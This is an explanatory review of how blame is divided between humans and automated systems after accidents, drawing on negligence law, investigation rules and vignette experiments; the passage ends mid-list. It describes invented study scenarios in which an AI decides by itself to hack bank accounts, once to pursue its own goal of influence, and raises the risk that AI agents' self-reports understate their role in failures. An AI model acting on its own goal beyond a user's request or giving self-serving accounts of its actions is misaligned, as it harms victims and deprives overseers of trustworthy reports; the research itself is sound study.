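# Blame attribution between humans and automated systems in accident investigation

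## Cause, blame and the records that machines keep

Investigators, courts, companies and the public have to decide what a person and an automated system each contributed to an accident, and who should be held responsible. An automated system is a machine that carries out a task, such as driving or flying, with some or no human control. Unlike in older accidents, much of the evidence comes from the system itself or from the company that built it. Psychologists, lawyers and accident investigators each study part of the problem, and they do not always mean the same thing by "blame".

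In an invented example, a driver is heading home at dusk with a driver-assistance system on. The system steers and controls the speed, and the driver must supervise it. A man crossing the road ahead is in view of the car's cameras for four seconds, but the car does not slow. The driver looks up from the centre screen and turns the wheel sharply, but too late, and the car hits the man. The turn of the wheel is an override, a human input that takes precedence over the system, and it switches the system off 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers call the moment when a system stops controlling the task a disengagement.

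After a collision, the driver tells the police that the car was driving and failed to brake. The company replies that watching the road was the driver's job. The system's log, a time-stamped record of its inputs, states and actions, lists its status at impact as "off". All three statements can be true without establishing what caused the collision.

### Cause, fault, blame and liability

An event is usually judged a cause of a collision if the collision would not have happened without it, which is known as a counterfactual test. By this test, the system's failure to brake and the driver's failure to look were both causes of the invented crash. Such a judgement, called a causal attribution, implies no criticism in itself, since even a wet road can be a cause.

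Fault adds a standard of conduct to causation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that American negligence law generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. They reduced these to three tests for the mock jurors in their experiment: whether the party lacked care, whether the harm would have occurred but for its conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. The car cannot be at fault in this sense because it is not a legal person. It cannot be a defendant or pay anyone, so a court must trace its actions to a human being or a company.

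The same division of fault can lead to very different liability, depending on the legal rule. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who is 1% at fault for an injury worth $100,000. The victim can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's share of fault, but nothing under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who is even partly at fault.

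Blame is a moral judgement about an agent. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish it from anger, which people can feel at the weather, and from the judgement that an event was bad or an act wrong. Someone may call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but anyone who blames a person must be able to give grounds. After an accident, those grounds come largely from records, so it matters who wrote them.

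### Safety investigations and liability inquiries

Different bodies examine cause and blame. A safety investigation aims to prevent a repeat of the accident and does not assign fault. A liability inquiry, which may be a court case, a prosecution or an insurance process, decides who is at fault and who pays.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines one or more "probable causes" of an accident through safety investigations that have no opposing parties and do not settle anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that air accident investigators elsewhere have the same aim under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. According to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United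 Nations' civil aviation agency, any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the safety investigation. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors of automated vehicle incidents on similar lines, but its published text still marks the clause on their purpose as prospective, meaning that it is not yet in force.

The law separates cause from blame only partly. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in civil suits for damages, but newspaper readers may still take "probable cause" for a verdict. The British Act forbids inspectors to express an opinion on blame, yet expressly lets them make findings from which a reader could infer it.

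Companies can also take part in safety investigations. The NTSB may admit an organisation as a "party" if its products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical staff. The maker of the car in the invented crash could therefore help investigators interpret the car's log. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, party representatives may not hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers, the NTSB can expel a party that withholds information, and only the NTSB decides how to test evidence and extract data. In Britain, a person who knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer to an inspector's formal demand would face up to two years in prison.

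### Shared control

Shared control means that a person and an automated system can both act, or that one must supervise the other. The specific arrangement determines what counts as a failure by the person.

For cars, the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must "constantly supervise" it (SAE, 2021). At Level 3, the driver must take over when the system requests it, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system never requires this. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), draws its main distinction between Levels 2 and 3. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a Level 2 system requires a fully engaged driver at all times, while an "automated driving system" (Levels 3 to 5) is meant to perform the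 whole driving task, within set conditions, without one.

The driver's glance at the centre screen was a lapse because the car in the invented crash is at Level 2; in a Level 4 car it would be ordinary use of the product. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attaches legal consequences to this difference. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits in position to control an authorised automated vehicle but is not controlling it while the feature is on. A further section, also not yet in force, frees that person from liability for how the vehicle is driven.

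In an airliner, the division of control between the pilots and the computer can change during a flight. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how Airbus flight computers work under several "control laws". Under Normal Law, the computer overrides any pilot input that would stall the aircraft. If a sensor reading goes missing, the aircraft can switch to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control and removes that protection. Legal responsibility does not change, because a decades-old federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

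Human supervision also varies with AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and can describe in words what they did. A user gives the agent a task and access to files or accounts, and may or may not approve each step. An agent that asks before every deletion is roughly like a Level 2 car. One that works overnight on standing permission is closer to a car with nobody at the wheel. The user may have switched between these arrangements by changing a setting and then forgotten about it. Two companies can also be involved, one that developed the model and another that deployed it.

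### The records and their keepers

An investigator of the invented crash, or of a similar failure by an AI agent, might have the following to work with.

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash | The vehicle, within a format that regulators set | The vehicle's owner or lessee |
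| Full system log | Inputs, states and actions of the automated system | The system, in a format its maker chose | The maker, or the vehicle until someone extracts it |
| Data sent to the maker | Selected signals and clips | The vehicle, under the maker's rules | The maker |
| Video | The road, the cabin or the street | Car cameras, dashcams, street cameras | The maker, owners, shops, police |
| Witness account | What a driver, passenger or bystander remembers | The witness | Police and investigators |
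| Company statement | The company's version of events | Company staff | The company, regulators, the press |
| AI agent's explanation | A verbal account of what it did and why | The language model | The user and the company that runs the agent |

The last three rows of the table are accounts by a person, a company or an AI agent, and they are self-reports only if the author took part in the event. Someone decided beforehand what the machine-written records at the top of the table would contain, so they are less neutral than they look.

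The event data recorder is the most regulated of these devices. The US regulator NHTSA defines it as a device that captures a vehicle's motion over time just before or during a crash, for later retrieval. A December 2024 rule raised the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025). PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* reports that the agency has since delayed the change. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may read them only in certain cases, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. No such statute covers all the data that a car sends to its manufacturer.

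United Nations rules of June 2026 require self-driving vehicles to have a separate data store so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The working party behind this kind of store settled on two main purposes, monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, others could use the data for liability, but this was not the primary goal. A record of who was in control at a given instant is useful, but it does not show who caused the collision, because the decisive failure may have occurred some seconds earlier.

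In the United States, a company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The invented crash would count, even though the system was recorded as "off" for the last 1.2 seconds.

### The path model of blame

Even with records of what happened, people still have to decide who is to blame. The path model of Malle and colleagues describes this process as a series of questions, each of which makes sense only after the previous one has been answered.

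1. Did something happen that violates a norm? A man lies injured in the road.
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, people may feel anger or grief, but there is nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally? If so, people weigh the agent's reasons, and blame is lighter where the reasons justify the act.
4. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it? This is the question of obligation.
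5. Could the agent have prevented it? This is the question of capacity, and it has two parts: the agent must have been able to foresee the outcome and physically able to avert it.

Nobody in the hypothetical crash meant to hit the pedestrian, so the argument is about each party's obligation and capacity to prevent it. The driver clearly had an obligation to watch the road. The driver's capacity is less certain, because it depends on how many seconds an attentive person would have had to react and whether the driver had reason to expect the system to miss a pedestrian. The company's engineers were not at the scene, but they had months to foresee the situation and the means to change the software.

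The engineers can be to blame without having touched the controls. In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) discuss a dog that bites a child in a park. People accept that the owner caused the bite by letting the dog run loose. The supervising driver's relation to the car is like the owner's relation to the dog, and so, in a different way, is the company's.

Whether the car itself can be blamed is a harder question for the model. Under it, an agent can be blamed only if it can understand and remember norms and adjust its conduct to them. An infant does not meet this condition, and on any ordinary view neither does a braking controller. Several experiments cited by Nguyen and colleagues show that people blame machines anyway. The answer is less clear for an AI agent that can recite the instruction it has just broken.

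Critics of the model include Spellman, who argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that blame and causal judgement repeatedly influence each other, so the wish to blame may affect how people judge cause. Some evidence suggests at least that causal ratings reflect more than physical contribution. In the three experiments of *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant people who had done the same thing. The effect arose because participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have changed the outcome. A driver who had read about the system's trouble with pedestrians at dusk might therefore seem more of a cause of the same crash than a driver who had not.

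Two experiments that both ask who was "responsible" may measure different things, because researchers have used "responsibility" to mean causality, foreknowledge, intention, obligation and blame itself. Malle and colleagues leave the word out of their model for this reason.

### Moral crumple zones and scapegoated machines

Blame can be misplaced in two opposite directions. Madeleine Clare Elish calls one of them the moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the Three Mile Island meltdown and the loss of Air France Flight 447, and writes that it is "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat". It can arise without anyone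 planning it. For instance, certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot is left to blame.

Scapegoating the machine is the reverse error of blaming an automated system for more than it caused, often to protect a person or a company. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" among four barriers to accountability in computing, as Elish recounts. Blaming the machine is sometimes justified because the software did fail, as in the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s.

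A company can gain from wrongly blaming either the driver or the software. Blaming the driver protects the product's reputation, while blaming "a software glitch" may draw attention away from the managers who approved the release. Knowing who benefits from an explanation is a reason to check it, but does not show whether it blames the driver too much or too little.

A self-exonerating bias is a systematic tendency of a record or self-report to understate its author's part in a failure. A clock that runs a second fast in some cars and a second slow in others causes errors but not this bias, because the errors don't consistently favor the system. Accurate entries can still produce the bias if the system records some moments and leaves out others.

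People suspect three things about accidents involving automated systems: that machine records, along with what companies and AI agents report, tend to clear the machine; that people blame machines for more than the machines caused; and that people take the blame in the machine's place. The last two could both be true of different accidents, or of different audiences judging the same one, but a single division of blame between one driver and one car cannot assign too much to both.

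### What proof of bias requires

A judgement is biased if it departs from the correct answer in a consistent direction, so a test of bias needs a correct answer for comparison. Most of the psychological research does not have one. In a vignette experiment, participants read short invented cases and rate cause or blame, and the researchers compare the ratings for a human and a machine. The results conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which participants blamed the automated driver less than the human when the two shared the driving and both erred, and another in which participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Even if every study agreed, a gap between ratings would not show that either rating was unfair, because the path model gives good reasons for a gap. A car with radar may have had more capacity than its driver to detect a pedestrian at dusk, and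 a driver whose only remaining task is to watch may have had the clearer obligation.

Many accidents have no single set of true causal shares to use as a benchmark for blame. The invented crash happened because neither the system nor the driver braked, and either could have prevented it, so each failure was fully necessary. Suppose that engineers replay the crash in simulation, and the car stops in time in 90 runs out of 100 with a working detection system, and in 60 out of 100 with the original system and an attentive driver. These made-up figures are useful for ranking the two failures by how much harm a repair would have prevented. But they add up to 150%, and physics does not determine how to scale them down to 100%. Any rule for doing so depends on a view about who ought to have acted. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives blameworthiness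 and intention their own formal definitions, alongside earlier formal accounts of causality. A benchmark likewise has to specify whether it measures causality, blameworthiness or intention.

Official outcomes do not divide blame numerically between people and machines. Juries assign percentages of fault, but none to the machine, because the law does not treat it as capable of fault. Investigators who determine probable cause name the causes without giving them numerical weights.

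Researchers can still test some attributions of blame. An experimenter can plant a fault in a system to know which component failed before anyone assigns blame. An investigator can check one party's account against evidence that the party did not produce, such as street camera footage or damage to the car. Researchers can also keep the facts of a case the same and change only whether the actor is a person or a machine. This shows whether the label alone changes people's blame ratings, but not which ratings are right.

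Claims about records are easier to test than claims about blame because a record can be wrong about plain facts, such as whether the system was on five seconds before impact or whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. But a single log error that made a car look blameless would be weak evidence that logs tend to favor machines. To test that, a researcher would need to choose many accidents without regard to what their logs showed, then count the errors and omissions that made the machine look better than it was as well as those that made it look worse.

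## Experiments that ask onlookers to divide the blame

Onlookers are people who judge an accident they had no part in. Psychologists mostly study their judgements through online vignette experiments, in which participants usually rate each party's blame or causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The ratings do not have to add up to 100, so a participant can blame both parties heavily. The results conflict largely because the vignettes set up different comparisons.

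### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes hypothetical cars with two drivers. The primary driver controls the car, and the secondary driver monitors and can intervene. Either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot, for instance, drives while a human monitors it, whereas Toyota's Guardian monitors a human driver.

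In the main stories, the car kills a pedestrian after one of two kinds of error. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course when the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver errs. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver keeps heading toward the pedestrian and the secondary driver does not swerve, so both err.

The first study had 786 American participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. When only one driver erred, participants rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other, whether the driver who erred was human or machine, with no reliable difference between the two cases. When both erred, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

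This gap arose because the machine's ratings fell when a human was in the car. A machine driver averaged 68 points when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did. In the second study, a machine driving alone averaged 76, against about 60 with a human monitor. Awad and Levine concluded that juries might excuse manufacturers too readily in such cases and put too little pressure on them to improve their cars.

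The fall in the machine's rating may be reasonable, however. If machines do all the driving, one company presumably built everything that failed. If a human was supposed to be monitoring, somebody else is responsible for part of the failure, and a careful reader could lower the machine's rating for that reason. But this would not explain why the human is rated higher than the machine.

The size of the gap also varied a great deal across the five studies.

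| Study | Participants who rated shared-control cars | Type of story | Human's rating minus machine's when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, Mechanical Turk | Plain text, one pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, Mechanical Turk | Plain text, one pedestrian | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, Mechanical Turk | Dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375, Mechanical Turk | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
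| 5 | 2,000, representative US sample | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

Studies 4 and 5 used the same design, so the fall from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably reflects who took part. The polling company YouGov supplied the sample for Study 5 and matched it to the US population. The median age in that sample was 49, compared with 32 or 33 in the first three studies. Most demographic subgroups (33 of 40) still blamed the human more, but 2.6 points is small on a 100-point scale. The first three studies also pooled ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, whereas the last two asked only about blame.

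The result for dilemmas is the least secure. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), found no reliable difference between human and machine in those stories. The published analysis left out participants who had rated a programmer rather than the car or the company, and it used a simpler statistical model. The earlier version also reports that participants thought the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain why they were lenient towards it.

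Another online experiment tested whether onlookers blame a driver less when the driver could hardly have prevented the crash. Its 250 participants, all licensed drivers, read about a partially automated car that had driven without trouble for a long time. In an emergency, the car prompted the driver to take over, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, distracted for a few seconds or distracted for minutes. The distraction was either deliberate, such as using the car's entertainment system, or unintended, such as thinking about dinner.

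Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness of the situation, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. Yet participants did not detectably assign less responsibility to drivers they thought were unable to avoid the crash. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and they judged drivers whose minds had wandered as harshly as those distracted by the entertainment system. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and they blamed neither more when the driver was less able to act.

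### One driver at a time

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), each participant read a set of stories in which either a human or a machine made a driving mistake and crashed, with no second driver to share the blame. The first study had 198 participants and compared simple situations with complex ones, which placed extra demands on the driver. The second had 317 participants and added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

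Participants in both studies blamed machines more than humans overall for the same mistakes, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. They also took difficulty into account. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines more than humans in both novel and complex situations. Franklin and colleagues had reason to expect this in complex situations, where fast calculation helps, but also to expect that people would excuse machines in novel ones, where automated systems still struggle.

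Participants considered a mistake more likely when a machine was driving, and they rated identical situations as more difficult for a machine. These answers count against one possible explanation, that people expect a machine to drive better than a human and judge it harshly when it does not. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may still hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not measure this directly. They also asked about expected mistakes only after participants had read several stories full of mistakes, which may have affected the answers.

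The kind of danger can change who receives more blame. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) asked 206 British participants to imagine themselves as passengers in six incidents. Half read that the driver was an advanced computer system and half that it was an experienced person, each with an "impeccable safety record". Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six incidents. In the other, pedestrians stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus as the car went around it. Participants blamed the human more in this case, perhaps because an alert person would have expected passengers to cross.

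A second experiment, with 200 people, tested this explanation by varying the warning signs in a story. In the strong-warning version, a pedestrian stands at the kerb facing the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the weak-warning version, the pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backwards into it. Participants blamed the machine more when the warning was weak and the human more when it was strong. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings, but it fits the idea that people expect machines to react quickly and humans to anticipate. In the path model of blame, these expectations concern capacity.

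Blame also depended on the outcome. In the first experiment, participants blamed the machine more than the human only if there was a collision. The gap disappeared when the car narrowly avoided one, and in the second experiment it tended to reverse.

In Liu and Du (2021), as summarized by the Society for Risk Analysis in *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants read about crashes of semi-automated cars caused by either the automation or the human driver. They assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than they did when a human caused it. They also judged the automation's crash to be more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. The researchers attributed the difference to stronger negative feelings about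 crashes caused by automation.

The experiment compared crashes that each had a single cause, so it does not show that people blame the system more than the driver whenever both are involved, though the summary's title could suggest this. The wording of the stories may also have contributed to the result. Zhang and colleagues point out that the stories described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". These are different failures, and readers may think that a product should never malfunction but accept that everyone's attention lapses.

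### A user, an AI agent and a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, replaced the car with an AI system that acts on a user's request. In their basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Fifty participants rated the AI at 78 for blame and the user at 45.

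The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the low-agency version, the user told it to break into the accounts. In the medium-agency version, he asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In the high-agency version, he only told the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI then formed its own goal of gaining influence and hacked the bank to get money.

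| AI's agency | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user's lower blame rating in the medium-agency story is unsurprising, because he made an innocent request there, whereas the low-agency story has him order a crime and calls him "malicious". The AI's ratings are more informative because it broke into the bank in both stories, yet it received 27 points more blame when it had chosen to do so.

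Participants gave nearly the same ratings in the medium-agency version, where the AI chose only the method, as in the high-agency version, where it chose both the goal and the method. The AI's choice of the crime seems to have been enough to shift the blame. The user in the high-agency version only talked about his plans but still received an average blame rating of 49, so a rating near 50 on these scales may not mean that participants thought someone was half to blame.

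In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave Henry Brown the instruction and he hacked the bank. They could then compare the answers with those from the second study to see how participants judged a human and an AI for the same part in the crime.

| Part played | Blame when a human did it | Blame when an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on that order | 87 | 47 |
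| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

In each role, participants blamed the human at least 20 points more than the AI. They also rated the human as more of a cause, but when they applied the counterfactual test of causation by estimating how likely the losses would have been without each party, their answers did not differ reliably between a human and an AI in the same role.

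The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the second was about seven years older on average. One of the swapped stories also describes the AI as "rogue", and in both it wants money for its own political campaign, which participants may have found hard to imagine. But the difference appeared in all four roles and was often large, so small changes in wording are unlikely to explain all of it.

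A fourth study added the company that had developed the AI. In the low-agency story, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer a blame rating of 78, compared with 88 for the user and 49 for the AI. They also thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm.

In the medium-agency story, the developer had failed to carry out adequate security tests, and participants judged the developer to be about as much of a cause as the AI. The AI's ratings changed little from the earlier study, but the user's blame fell from about 50 to 36. Participants had an extra reason to blame the user in the new story, because he left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, even though the developer expected users to watch it. The presence of a company with a serious lapse apparently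 affected the user's blame more.

The user's ratings also fell in a fifth study, which described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the crime and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, the user's blame dropped from about 50 to 28, while the language model received 70 and the tool 79, although nobody told participants that the ratings had to add up to a fixed total. Describing the machine as separate parts made the human look less blameworthy, so the way an accident report lists the parties might also influence its readers.

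### Trainees, tools and managers

In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) compared driving with air traffic control. Their first study had 301 British participants, and their second had a nationally representative British sample of 988. Each participant considered one of three arrangements, in which the AI was a tool that analysed information for a human, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager that controlled everything without human intervention. Participants then rated the human and the AI on a 10-point scale.

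On average, participants blamed the AI more, by about half a point in air traffic control and 0.7 points in driving. But in both fields, when the AI was a trainee, they blamed its human supervisor more. The AI trainee had made a misjudgement and the supervisor had failed to intervene, much as in the missed interventions that Awad and Levine studied. This supports their result in a different population and a second field.

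The other two arrangements are harder to interpret. When the AI was a tool, the human misjudged the situation based on the tool's miscalculation, yet participants blamed the AI more. This seems to conflict with the result for Carro and Lagnado's low-agency story, in which the AI also did as a human wished and received much less blame. However, the tool had misled its user, whereas the AI in the bank story had carried out its instructions correctly.

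When the AI was a manager, the human had no part in the decision, yet Mei and colleagues found that participants blamed this human about as much as one who had misjudged while using a tool. Participants may have been rating how blameworthy each kind of operator would be for a failure in general, rather than dividing the blame for one incident.

Two further papers studied humans and machines that acted more independently of each other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. The human and the machine each acted autonomously, and either could break or follow a norm. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken the norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

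In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared human drivers and soldiers with people who had handed the same task to an autonomous vehicle or robot. Participants blamed those who did the task themselves more than those who delegated it. As the human became less involved in the harm, participants shifted blame to other parties.

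### Why the results point in different directions

The table below sets out what each experiment compared.

| Study | Comparison | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine | Human and machine share a car; one errs | Whichever erred |
| Awad and Levine | Human and machine share a car; both err | Human |
| Distracted-driver experiment | Driver, car and maker after a failed takeover | Driver |
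| Franklin and colleagues | Human or machine drives alone and errs | Machine |
| Society for Risk Analysis, on Liu and Du | Crash caused by automation or by a human | Automation and its maker |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human or machine drives alone | Machine if the danger was sudden; human if there were clear warnings |
| Carro and Lagnado | User and AI in the same story | User who ordered the crime; AI that chose it |
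| Carro and Lagnado | Human and AI in the same role in different stories | Human |
| Mei and colleagues | Human and AI operators in three arrangements | AI, except when a human supervised it |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine act independently | Whichever broke a norm |

Differences in the number of drivers and errors explain much of the conflict. Mei and colleagues similarly report that, in earlier research on cars, people blamed a machine more than a human when each drove alone, but blamed the human more when the two shared the driving. When a human supervises the machine and both fail, participants can blame a person who had a clear duty to step in, which they cannot do when the machine drives alone.

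The way participants make the comparison may also matter. In the shared-car experiments, each participant rates both the human and the machine, and so can compare them directly. In the experiments with one driver, different people rate the human and the machine. Someone who gives a machine 70 points may be comparing it with an ideal machine, while someone who gives a human 65 may be thinking of ordinary drivers. The five-point gap would not show that either person thinks machines are more to blame than humans. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Carro and Lagnado also compared separate groups when they swapped the roles, and found more blame for the human.

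Foreseeability helps explain some of the remaining differences. The human who fails to brake for passengers leaving a bus has missed a warning that people expect a person to understand. A supervising driver has a more general warning, because the need for supervision implies that the automation can fail. Many participants in the distracted-driver experiment said the driver had chosen to use the system and should have known what it required.

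The results may also depend on whether participants can blame the company. Awad and Levine asked some people to rate the car and others to rate its maker, and the two received similar ratings. In experiments that ask only about the machine, participants who are angry with the company can express that blame only by rating the machine. But letting participants blame the company does not always reduce the blame they assign to the human. The developer's lapse reduced the user's blame in the bank story, whereas participants in the distracted-driver experiment could rate the manufacturer and still held the driver mainly responsible. One difference is that only the bank story described something specific that the company had done wrong.

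People seem to blame a machine more when they think it acted on its own decision. This is the clearest pattern in the bank stories, and other experiments have found that people assign more agency and blame to the same machine when the story calls it an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". This might also explain why Meier and colleagues found no special leniency towards machines. Their machines acted autonomously, while a machine that shared control of a car with a human was supposed to correct the human or be corrected.

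These findings suggest that onlookers would blame the driver in the invented crash at dusk somewhat more than the car, because both failed, the driver had a duty to supervise, and the car was not acting alone. If onlookers learned that the company had known about the system's trouble with pedestrians, they would probably blame the driver less. But none of the car experiments tested that exact change, and the bank stories are a rather distant substitute.

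### Difference and bias

Most of these experiments give no reason to expect equal ratings for the human and the machine, so a difference in ratings is not by itself evidence of bias. In Awad and Levine's stories, for example, both the human and the machine fail to swerve. But the human can understand a duty and feel bound by it, while people rating the machine may be judging engineers who do not appear in the story.

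The role swap is a fairer test because the human and the AI do the same thing. The extra blame for the human may still be justified, since most people would say that a man ordered to rob a bank is free to refuse, and they may doubt that an AI has the same freedom. The gap in causal ratings is more puzzling, because participants thought that the human and the AI had made about the same difference to the outcome. But earlier research on knowledge and causal ratings found that people often use "cause" to mean more than making a difference, so the gap may reflect how they use the word.

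In the experiment by Franklin and colleagues, participants generally blamed drivers less in harder situations. They thought the situations were harder for machines, yet they blamed machines more. That would be inconsistent if only the driver's capacity mattered, but participants may have thought that a company should not put a car on the road until it can handle such situations. The experiment cannot show whether they held machines to an unfair standard or a demanding one.

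Zhang and colleagues found that participants blamed the machine more than the human only when the car hit something, even though it swerved in the same way in the near misses. If participants held machines to a higher standard of driving, they should have blamed the machine more for the swerve in both cases. They may have treated the near miss as evidence that the car had driven well, which would make their judgement less arbitrary. Even so, a difference that depends on the outcome looks more like a reaction to harm than a settled view of how well machines should drive.

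The distracted-driver experiment is the most likely to show bias against humans, because the researchers compared blame with a stated benchmark that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the outcome. Participants recognised that drivers had become less able to control the outcome but did not blame them less, as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would predict.

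However, the benchmark can be challenged. A drunk driver is also less able to brake in time, and nobody thinks this excuses them. Someone who chooses to use the entertainment system while supervising a car has caused their own inability, so it is reasonable to blame them for that choice. This argument is weaker for a driver whose mind wanders, because research on human supervision shows that attention tends to drift during long periods of monitoring, even when the person has not decided to stop watching. Participants nevertheless blamed both drivers about equally. The researchers had not told them about this tendency, so they may have been willing to excuse the driver whose mind wandered if they had known the task was unreasonable.

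There are also practical reasons for caution in applying any of these ratings to actual accidents:

- **The facts are certain.** The story tells participants who erred and often why. After a real crash, the parties may dispute whether the system detected the pedestrian at all, and the public may hear the company's account first. These experiments therefore say little about how people respond to a log or a press statement that favours one side.
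- **Nothing depends on the answer.** Participants do not have to defend their ratings, pay compensation or face the victim's family. Awad and Levine note that hypothetical and real choices differ mainly when people decide how they themselves would act, and that judgements of others may be more stable. They also acknowledge that emotional details and opinion pieces could change the public's reaction.
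- **The samples are narrow.** Most participants were British or American members of online panels. In the distracted-driver experiment, 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. Opinions may change with experience: in an earlier field study by Liu and colleagues, which the Society for Risk Analysis also describes, 300 people rode in a semi-automated car and came away with more trust and fewer negative feelings.

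Some of the findings are better supported than others. When both the human supervisor and the machine fail, people blamed the human more in several American samples and a representative British one, although the difference was small in the largest American sample. Separate experiments by different teams found extra blame for a machine driving alone, but this effect depends on the situation and sometimes reverses. Neither finding shows that people are generally unfair to machines or that they always protect them.

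## Experiments that ask jurors to divide legal fault

Unlike an onlooker who rates each party separately, a juror must divide 100% of the fault, and none of it can go to the machine. In the invented crash at dusk, a juror who thinks the car was 20% to blame must assign that 20% to the company, the driver or the pedestrian. If the 20% were left unassigned and each defendant paid only its own share, nobody would pay for a fifth of the injury.

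Experiments can show whether jurors want to blame the machine and how they reassign that blame when they can't, because researchers can first offer the machine as an option and then remove it. Real verdict forms don't provide this information because they omit the machine from the start.

### What jurors do with the machine's share

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide legal fault in invented lawsuits. They recruited the participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, through the online research panel Prolific. Each participant judged two of four lawsuits, which produced 398 records. In every lawsuit, a victim who has lost $100,000 sues both the user of an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

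- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them the AI system, and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who pays a ransom. Nobody knows which tool made that recording.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet, ignores its advice to see a doctor, and adds a weekly fast that a friend suggested. The fast, not the diet, damages his kidneys.
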